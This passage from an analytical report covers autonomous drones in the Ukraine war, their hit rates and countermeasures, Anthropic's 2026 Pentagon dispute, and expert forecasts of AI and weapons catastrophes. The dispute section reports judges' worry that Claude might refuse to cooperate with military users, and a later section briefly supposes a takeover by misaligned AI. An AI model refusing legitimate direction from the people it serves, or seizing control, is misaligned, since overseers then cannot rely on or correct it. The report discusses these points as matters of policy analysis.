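| Search | Look for targets in an area (Russia's V2U, probably) | Search through the drone's camera |
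| Recognise | Pick out vehicles and people about 1 kilometre away | Check what the software has found |
| Decide | Choose a target (the V2U, probably) | Choose or approve the target |
| Strike | Steer to the target after the radio link fails | Lock the software on to the target |
| Coordinate | Fly in loose groups (the V2U, reportedly) | Divide up the work between drones |
| Resupply | Fly back to base | Charge, repair, arm and transport the drones |

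Navigation is one of the most advanced autonomous functions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes long-range Ukrainian drones that follow routes of more than 1,000 points to avoid air defences. If jamming blocks satellite signals, a computer works out the drone's position by comparing images from the drone's camera with stored pictures of the ground.

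The range at which software can identify targets has also increased, from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in ideal conditions by early 2025.

Most of the autonomy is in the strike itself. In a demonstration for CSIS by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a pilot spotted a moving truck and flipped a switch. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone towards it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the company's drone, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres.

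Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its units used more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, and that it wanted to put such software on every front-line drone. An operator still made the final decision to strike, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus, citing Business Insider.

Coordination between machines is much less advanced. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. CSIS found that swarms whose members share information and adapt together existed only in small experiments.

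### The V2U and other disputed cases

The strongest evidence of a drone choosing its own targets concerns the V2U, a small Russian aircraft with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that the V2U is "likely" a fully autonomous weapon. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other link to an operator, but carried a computer powerful enough to run recognition software.

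Without a link, nobody could have approved a target after launch. This does not prove the drone chose its own target, because a weapon sent to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link either. Bondar also relies on reports of V2Us selecting targets independently and using visual markings to fly in groups.

Russia was using 30 to 50 V2U autonomous loitering munitions a day in May 2025, according to an estimate by the Ukrainian expert Serhii Beskrestnov in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Even 50 a day would be about 18,000 a year, less than half a percent of the roughly 4 million FPV drones Russia may have made in 2025.

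Bondar reports that V2U drones have caused civilian casualties, whereas Gisel of the ICRC said in August 2026 that there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons targeting people. Both statements may be true. The V2U's warhead can wreck a vehicle, so even a drone whose software recognises only vehicles can kill the people inside them.

A Russian strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is harder to classify. Salon reports that operators chose the station as the target area and that software on a different type of drone picked the exact point to hit. The strike was therefore not fully autonomous, but the software did more than follow a target that a pilot had marked.

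The best-known earlier case, from Libya, is weak evidence that a weapon has killed someone without an operator deciding to attack. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces there in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a link to its operator, but did not establish that it had done so in Libya or that it had killed anyone. Its maker, STM, later said that an operator has to press a button before it attacks.

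Reports on wars in the Middle East often group autonomous weapons with AI that only advises people. Gulf News says analysts have noted the use of autonomous weapons in American attacks on Iran in 2026, but it names no weapon. It gives more detail about software that helps people select targets, and quotes the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli as saying the Americans struck as many as 1,000 targets a day. Truthout's *The UN and Red Cross Are Calling for Restrictions on AI Drones* says autonomous weapons are killing people in Gaza, but the products it describes there are targeting platforms, and people may still approve the strikes.

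Both sides in Sudan's civil war have attacked with drones, which is not in itself evidence of autonomy.

### Hit rates and who measured them

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time on most missions. Makers and users of on-board guidance report far better results. The table also includes a brigade's results, reported by the Kyiv Independent, and an official's estimate from GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

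| Source of the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Operators interviewed by CSIS | 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | no figure |
| CSIS's general estimate | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Founder of The Fourth Law, on one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| Unnamed Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% | no figure |

None of these figures comes from an independent trial. They are also not fully independent of one another, because CSIS interviewed Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, for its study. Some of the improvement may come from better crews or easier missions. A fair comparison would have similar pilots fly both kinds of drone against similar targets.

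Success rates also depend on what counts as a hit. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of its target. It will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where it can destroy it. The success rate would look higher if units counted only drones that got close enough to lock on, not those that crashed or never found a target.

Still, the claimed improvement fits another figure in the CSIS study, which reports that units with guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Using eight or nine drones per hit means a success rate of 11 to 13 percent, while a 75 percent rate means about 1.3 drones per hit.

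Azhnyuk made a much larger claim to NPR, that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". If a drone already hits its target 20 percent of the time, better accuracy can improve its results no more than fivefold. The rest would have to come from one person using many more drones or from finding more targets.

Adoption has also fallen short of early hopes. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of that year's total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, and expected a twelvefold increase in killing power. But if half the drones in a fleet became three or four times as accurate, the fleet would score only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Salon's report suggests that guided drones still made up far less than half of the total in September 2026.

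Aguirre assumes that half of all drones in a massacre would kill someone. Even an 80 percent hit rate would not confirm this, because in Ukraine a pilot has usually found the target first, the target is often a vehicle, and not every hit kills.

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

A jammer floods the radio frequencies that a drone uses, so the pilot loses the video feed, control of the drone or both. Portable Russian jammers protect an area within about 200 to 300 metres of a vehicle or position, according to CSIS. A remotely flown drone therefore loses contact near its target, when accurate steering matters most. If its software locks on to the target from 500 metres away, the drone can cross the jammed area without the pilot.

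Guidance software also helps where nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* recounts that one Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that without the software he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

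Autonomous functions also reduce the training soldiers need. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with these functions in half an hour to a day. The Fourth Law's guidance module, which can be added to an ordinary drone, cost only 50 to 100 dollars.

Russia's Molniya drone shows how quickly simple terminal guidance can spread. The drone is made of foam and plywood and initially cost about 300 dollars, and Bondar writes that every mass-produced model now has basic terminal guidance. After an operator picks the target, the software tracks a moving shape that stands out from the background, without identifying whether it is a tank or a bus. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with some 400 of the far more expensive Lancet.

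An army can counter jamming without letting software choose targets. With terminal guidance, the pilot still makes that choice. A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in control throughout the flight, but it adds weight and limits range. An army has a stronger reason to use full autonomy when it wants to search beyond the reach of any reliable link, or has too few pilots for its drones.

### What still goes wrong

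Recognition software that performs well in tests can fail in battle. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns and hide the real ones. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade camera images, and towns contain many more objects that the software could mistake for a target. Developers retrain their software as the enemy changes its camouflage, so a success rate from one month may not hold the next.

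Errors have more time to develop on longer flights. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might malfunction and threaten civilians or its own side. He expected drones to still need operators in the medium term, at least to direct them to the right area.

Manufacturers claim better performance than others can confirm. The makers of two Ukrainian guidance systems told CSIS that their systems could hit targets moving at 64 and 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The Russian company behind the Lancet said it struck a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that a person was probably steering the Lancet.

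Claims about swarms have less support. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted them since 2021, including a large drone that would command up to ten smaller ones, but Bondar found no evidence that any reached the battlefield. Russia often uses half-finished weapons in combat, so she thinks a working swarm would probably have appeared there. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) likewise described Russian and Ukrainian drones as having only limited AI functions.

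Batteries limit how long electric drones can fly, however good their software is. The electric V2U flies for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. The Russians made a version that stays up much longer, but it carries extra batteries in place of the warhead.

As Choussat argued, many of these problems matter less to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, so the poor performance of autonomous weapons in battle is only partly reassuring about the risk of a massacre.

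### What it costs to stop a drone

Defenders often pay far more than attackers. A Patriot missile costs about 4 million dollars, which is 80 to 200 times the common estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 dollars for a Shahed-type drone. Truthout reports that Iran used cheap drones to deplete American stocks of expensive interceptors in 2026, but gives no numbers.

Ukraine uses cheaper defences, such as small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs 3,000 dollars and half miss, destroying an attacking drone costs 6,000 dollars on average. That is a good price against a Shahed but a poor one against an FPV drone. Guns use much cheaper ammunition, but they protect only a small area and their crews have little time to fire.

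Britain's defence ministry says a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about 10 pounds. The American company Epirus says its Leonidas microwave weapon, which damages electronics, disabled 49 drones at once in a 2025 test. Neither claim accounts for the price of the weapon or comes from a long campaign. Lasers work less well in fog and rain and have to target drones one at a time. A microwave weapon can stop several at once, including drones whose on-board guidance protects them from jamming.

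Nets are cheap and stop radio-controlled, fibre-optic and autonomous drones. But soldiers have to put them up in advance and repair them after each hit, and people have to stay behind them.

Ukraine says it hit 408,000 Russian drones between January and late October 2026. That equals about 7 percent of Russia's drone production over that period on the higher production estimate, or 28 to 42 percent on the lower one. The interception rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody has published how many of the drones Russia produced were flown.

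Near the front, attackers seem to have an advantage, though not an overwhelming one. A module costing less than 100 dollars can get a drone past a jammer, and replacing a drone costs the attacker less than firing missiles at it costs the defender. But nets, decoys and bad weather still work against guided drones, and cheaper interceptors or microwave weapons could shift the advantage back to defenders.

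A surprise drone attack might succeed more often against a city without jammers, nets or gun crews than against a defended trench. But the attacker would first have to bring the drones within range, and the city could soon organise warnings. Ukrainian civilians report approaching drones and missiles through an app with about 200,000 active users. Their reports reach air-defence officers within seconds, and the app warns people who may be in danger.

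### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops Claude, lost military business in 2026 partly because it would not supply AI for fully autonomous weapons. Its contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

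Amodei refused, saying he could not "in good conscience" agree, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). Anthropic said the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might be critical to national defence. It said that it had offered to help make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

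The Pentagon replied that a private company should not be able to restrict military action. The government argued in court that Anthropic's limits could disable military systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In March Hegseth declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran later that month.

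Two lawsuits under different laws then produced opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the Pentagon's action "illegal and baseless". Her order left the military free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority did not require evidence of hostile intent. The judges considered it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate, partly because it had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

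In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

A commander might not be able to depend on Claude, either because it could make dangerous mistakes, as Anthropic feared, or because it could refuse requests, as the government feared. Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because the company lost business over it, though a reputation for caution also has commercial value. The court rulings concerned the government's conduct and do not measure how accurately Claude could choose targets.

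Anthropic's warning also concerns large, general-purpose models. Azhnyuk told NPR that the software in his drones is very different from the AI behind Claude. The warning is therefore more relevant to an AI that would command an army than to a small program that follows a truck for 500 metres.

### From the front line to other continents

Near a front, an autonomous weapon has to do very little by itself. Soldiers launch it within range of the enemy, other drones may already have found the target, and crews behind the line prepare the next weapon. The V2U drone needs less help after take-off than most others, but people still have to bring it to the front and launch it.

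Long-range strikes are much harder, even against stationary targets such as buildings. One operator of Ukraine's Lyutyi drone told CSIS about a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. He usually received a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, based on satellite images and information about air defences. People mostly steered the final approach.

Searching a continent for people would require keeping drones overhead for far longer. If each drone could stay up for an hour, keeping one over a single village for 30 days would take 720 flights, even if every replacement arrived on time.

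Searching all the land outside Antarctica once, about 135 million square kilometres, would take roughly 1.1 million one-hour drone flights. Ukraine's forces received more FPV drones than that in 2025. The estimate assumes that a drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour and can recognise people 1 kilometre away on either side, so it searches 120 square kilometres in an hour. That recognition range is generous.

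A single sweep by drones would miss people indoors or under trees, and others could return to places already searched. The attacker would have to repeat the search for months, with launch sites, power and spare parts on every continent. No army has shown that drones can do this without people, and the war in Ukraine doesn't test it because both armies have crews and supply lines close behind the front.

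## What forecasts say about dates and probabilities

In 2015 AI researchers signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They were probably right, because by late 2025 Russia was launching V2U drones that had no link to an operator and probably chose their own targets.

But a forecast that something will be feasible is easy to fulfil. By the ICRC's definition, navies already had autonomous weapons in 2015, so the forecast would have been true the day it appeared. If the signatories meant weapons that hunt people, the evidence that it came true is weaker, because in August 2026 Gisel still knew of no confirmed case.

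In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin forecast tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. That looks at least 40 times too high, even if output doubles every year until the decade ends. He was describing what industry could make, not what governments would order, but he also expected drones to cost less than a hundredth of what Ukraine pays.

His forecast for computing was more accurate. The best self-driving systems of 2018 used about 500 watts and weighed kilograms, and he thought a version small enough for a drone would take at least five to ten years. Seven years later, the V2U drone carried a computer that could run recognition software, though recognizing a vehicle from the air is easier than driving a car autonomously.

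Maas and colleagues thought many military uses of AI would look "mundane" in the near term. They quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected most of them to be in logistics and training, away from the battlefield. They also thought practical obstacles would slow adoption in many armed forces for about a decade, especially of complex swarms.

They have been right about swarms so far, and people still fly most drones. But AI reached the battlefield sooner than Horowitz's remark suggested, for example in Ukraine's guided drones. Maas and colleagues also expected the need for powerful computers and scarce expertise to limit the spread of military AI. Those limits may apply to the largest models, but not to cheap guidance modules.

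On numbers, they made the opposite mistake to Turchin's, because they relied on a market forecast that was far too low.

### The 2022 tournament and Toby Ord's estimates

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and wrote down their reasons.

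The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Participants estimated the chance that AI or nuclear weapons would cause each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A drone campaign that killed 50 million people would not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

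In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2120. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 beside Ord's figures. Most of the forecasts come from summaries that Rose Hadshar and Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. The experts' totals come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

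| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% | no estimate |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% | 4% | 8% | no estimate |
| Any cause kills over 10% | 9% | 20% | no estimate |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Extinction through nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Extinction through disease | 0.012% | 1.01% | 3.3% |
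| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. This fits the argument that even a very large nuclear war would leave survivors.

The experts' figures for AI, nuclear weapons and disease come from different groups, each judging its own field. This may explain why the extinction figure is higher for disease than for nuclear weapons. Only seven specialists in biological risk completed the final survey, and eight of the fourteen who began were graduate students.

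The organisers also feared that debating deadly diseases would produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about disease only in surveys, without discussion or written reasons. In those surveys, superforecasters gave a 0.8 percent chance that an engineered disease would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams reports that superforecasters, and the experts as a group, thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or extinction. That is evidence against ranking biological weapons first, although Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics well above that from nuclear war.

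None of these estimates is for autonomous weapons. Hadshar's summary lists nanobots, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains among the methods participants named when they discussed how AI might kill everyone. It does not mention drones. Skeptical participants thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically and that an AI would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places. These objections also apply to drone swarms.

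Turchin's 1 percent estimate covers only drone swarms and has no deadline. It is more than twice the superforecasters' figure for extinction through AI of any kind and equal to their figure for extinction from all causes. Anyone who applied his estimate to this century and also accepted the superforecasters' all-cause figure would have to believe that swarms account for all of the extinction risk. His estimate is easier to reconcile with the AI experts' 3 percent.

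The table has no estimate for chemical weapons either. The closest is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation from past biological and chemical attacks, which gave an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year, or about 0.01 percent over 75 years. That estimate does not separate chemical weapons from biological ones.

### Later estimates of nuclear war

Autonomous weapons could threaten human survival indirectly, by making nuclear war more likely. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters.

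The superforecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.83 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. A war that kills 800 million people should be much less likely than one that kills 10 million, and five extra years cannot explain much of the difference. Different people may have taken part, and those in the later study focused on one subject. Even so, superforecasters' estimates can evidently be wrong by a factor of two or more.

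Aguirre used a 0.5 to 20 percent chance of nuclear war to calculate the harm from escalation. The newer estimates fall within that range, but they cover much smaller wars than those he had in mind. If the chance is 5 percent and autonomous weapons raise it by a tenth, they add half a percentage point. That comes to 50,000 expected deaths if the war kills 10 million people, and 20 million if it kills 4 billion. The size of the war therefore affects the result far more than the choice between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates.

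### How 272 experts ranked the risks from AI

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), compared weapons with other dangers from AI by asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

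For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than 100 billion dollars, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts divided the points separately for two scenarios, one in which the world takes no new precautions against AI risks and one in which it takes practical, cost-effective precautions.

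Separately, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The table shows the three risks with the highest chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical precautions | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

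Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern, although nearly three-quarters of the experts left them out of their top three. The probabilities are too close to rank, because the 95 percent interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 percent) overlaps heavily with the other two intervals.

The 21 percent estimate covers autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost 100 billion dollars would count, so the estimate is not the chance that weapons will kill a million people. WannaCry and NotPetya did about a seventh of that 100 billion dollars in damage. An expert who expected one much worse cyberattack and no drone massacres could give a high number.

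The experts also gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent, and superforecasters at 0.01 percent. However, the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required 800 times as many deaths and excluded financial losses.

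The study is better evidence that specialists consider AI-enabled weapons a leading concern than that autonomous weapons are likely to kill a million people by 2030.

### When advanced AI might arrive

Turchin thought that swarms could become a global danger in their own right only if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived late. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger placed killer swarms in a stage that could begin as early as 2024, when AI might control drones and cars but could not yet match people at most work. They took their dates from a 2017 survey of researchers, which gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. On those dates, simple swarms could have been a major danger for about 37 years before more capable AI became a greater one.

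Many forecasters now expect a much shorter gap. In July 2026, the forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

Others expect AGI much later. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This demanding definition may explain some of the gap between 2032 and 2050.

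Building a drone for everyone alive would take about nine years even if output doubled every year. There will be too little time for that if general AI arrives in 2032, but there could be enough if it arrives in 2050. An attack on a single city needs far fewer drones and could come before general AI in either case. Turchin added that a drone catastrophe might stop people from building more advanced AI.

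Drones would still be dangerous if AGI arrived early. If AGI ran the robots that built drones, the largest swarms might appear only after AI had become very capable. But an AI that met the institute's standard for AGI might still be unable to do physical work. People would then still have to build the factories, and drone production might not speed up until years after AGI arrived.

Forecasters' estimates of extinction risk also depend on when they expect AGI. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent.

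On the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to doubt their low estimates of the risk from AI, though they could be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that killing everyone is extremely hard.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk because forecasters wait decades to learn whether they were right, and few short-term events are reliable signs of long-run outcomes.

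Forecasters can use past cases to estimate some dangers much better than others. To estimate the risk from natural disease, tournament participants could count past epidemics that had killed more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. They usually arrived at a rate of about 0.3 percent a year, which would imply at least a 20 percent chance of another by 2100. Most then lowered the figure to allow for modern medicine. For most of their questions about biological weapons, there were no past cases to count. There have also been no massacres by autonomous weapons, so forecasters have to start from assumptions about production, motives and defence.

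The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The five AI experts who were best at this gave a 3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, compared with 12 percent for all the AI experts, but five is a small sample. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with colleagues more than insight into AI.

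The choice of participants probably raised some estimates. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. In the Delphi study, some experts nominated themselves, and only a fifth of those the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People who already think AI is dangerous may be more willing to spend hours answering questions about it.

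The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they gave and in whether they asked for a percentage or for odds. Experts are probably harder to sway, but the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent.

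The larger problem for autonomous weapons is that existing forecasting questions combine different causes of disaster. If a misread radar signal led an AI to recommend a nuclear strike, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under nuclear weapons. If a government deliberately used a million drones against civilians, forecasters might not count the attack as an AI catastrophe.

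Researchers would learn more by asking forecasters for the chance that autonomous weapons directly kill at least a million people within five years, by 2035 and by 2050, excluding deaths from any nuclear, chemical or biological weapons used in the same war. They could separately ask how much the risk of nuclear war would fall if no country used AI in its nuclear command system or to track its rivals' submarines. The answers would still be guesses, but a forecaster who worried about drone massacres would no longer give the same number as one who worried only about cyberattacks.

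## How distant and near dangers are weighed against each other

A government or donor with a limited budget has to choose between dangers that differ in size, timing and certainty. Forecasts alone aren't enough to make that choice, because a small chance of extinction may matter more than a likely massacre, and money does little good against a danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

### An example with invented numbers

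Most comparisons use five quantities: the probability of a disaster by some date, the number of deaths, the chance that the damage would be permanent, the share of the risk that extra money would remove, and how much others already spend. Extra money tends to remove less risk when others already spend more, because the first few million dollars usually go to the cheapest and most effective measures.

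The table gives invented numbers for three dangers and for a donor with an extra 10 million dollars.

| | Drone massacres | Engineered pandemic | Takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% by 2035 | 2% by 2045 | 0.1% by 2060 |
| Deaths if it happens | 2 million | 50 million | 8 billion |
| Chance that the loss is permanent | none | 1 in 1,000 | certain |
| Already spent each year | $20 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
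| Share of the risk that an extra $10 million removes | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The expected number of lives saved is:

probability × deaths × share of the risk removed

For drone massacres, that is 10% × 2 million × 5%, or 10,000 lives. The next table compares this result with two other ways of counting.

| Way of counting | Drone massacres | Engineered pandemic | Takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
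| Only people alive at the time | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Extra weight for permanent loss | 10,000 | 85,000 | 404,000 |
| Extra weight, with a discount for the chance to act later | 10,000 | 42,500 | 40,400 |

A different danger ranks first under each way of counting. The second row adds 800 billion lives to the toll of a permanent loss, a hundred times the present population, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. For the pandemic, this adds 2% × 1/1,000 × 0.5% × 800 billion, or 80,000 lives. Some philosophers would use a far larger number than 800 billion, while people who care only about those alive at the time would use zero.

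The third row discounts for the chance that somebody else would do the same work later, when people understand the danger better. The assumed chance is zero for drones, 50 percent for the pandemic and 90 percent for AI. If the donor applies this discount without the extra weight for extinction, drones lead by even more, with 10,000 lives compared with 2,500 for the pandemic and 400 for AI.

Changing the probability can matter more than changing the method. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3 percent. If the donor uses that figure instead of the invented 0.1 percent, AI ranks first whichever method the donor chooses.

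The discount is probably the easiest number to get wrong. Waiting makes sense if a danger gives clear warning and leaves time to respond. A takeover by AI might do neither, and a 90 percent discount would be far too high if general AI arrives in 2032. A first drone massacre would leave governments in place to respond, and people could learn from it, which is a reason to discount the nearer danger a little too.

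### Whether autonomous weapons distract from greater dangers

Kyle Bogosian, the sceptic who later debated Aguirre, wrote the post *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts had asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. He argued that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, should put no effort into stopping these weapons. Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army.

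Bogosian doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons would protect anyone from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because such an AI would have many other ways to take control. He also doubted that a ban would slow the race to build general AI, because countries want it for their economies as well as their armies. And he thought arms control worked only for weapons that states did not consider vital.

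The post's argument implies that the campaign is a distraction, though the post doesn't say so, because the people and money behind a useless ban could have gone to something else. Aguirre described a similar view in his 2020 essay, that autonomous weapons are "somebody else's problem" and matter less than other causes. The same argument would favor work on pandemics if a contagious disease could kill far more people than drones could for the same money.

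In a second post, *On AI weapons*, Bogosian, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as kbog (2019), still found no compelling reason to oppose the weapons. But he thought their critics worried too much about accidents and moral dilemmas, and too little about who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power. Forethought's report on coups addressed that danger six years later.

Aguirre's main reply in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* is that governing autonomous weapons is practice for governing general AI. Both involve rival governments, secrecy, a temptation to race and machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. In both cases, the danger comes at first from systems that work badly and later from how well they work. Existing institutions offer little such practice. Bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development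 tend to leave military questions out of their AI work to make agreement easier, but those questions would be central to the worst kind of race.

Bogosian agreed that military AI could be useful practice but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that few machines face stricter safety demands than those that kill people, so he wanted researchers to help armies test them. He thought a complete ban would lose that opportunity. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone was proposing a complete ban, and that engineers could still work on defensive and non-lethal systems. He wanted governments to practise agreeing with their rivals on which decisions people may hand over to machines.

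They also disagreed about precedents. Bogosian asked what the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, had taught anyone about coordinating on general AI. These mines meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so most countries have already banned one type of autonomous weapon that targets people. Aguirre preferred the biological weapons treaty of 1972 as a model.

The later history of the Ottawa Treaty supports Bogosian on arms control. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave it because they thought they might need mines. The biological weapons treaty gives Aguirre some support. Its members promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and in 1993 governments completed a chemical weapons treaty with much stronger powers. One agreement can therefore lead to another, but in this case the second took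 21 years. If general AI arrives within a decade, governments may need to agree on how to control it before they have had enough practice at making such agreements.

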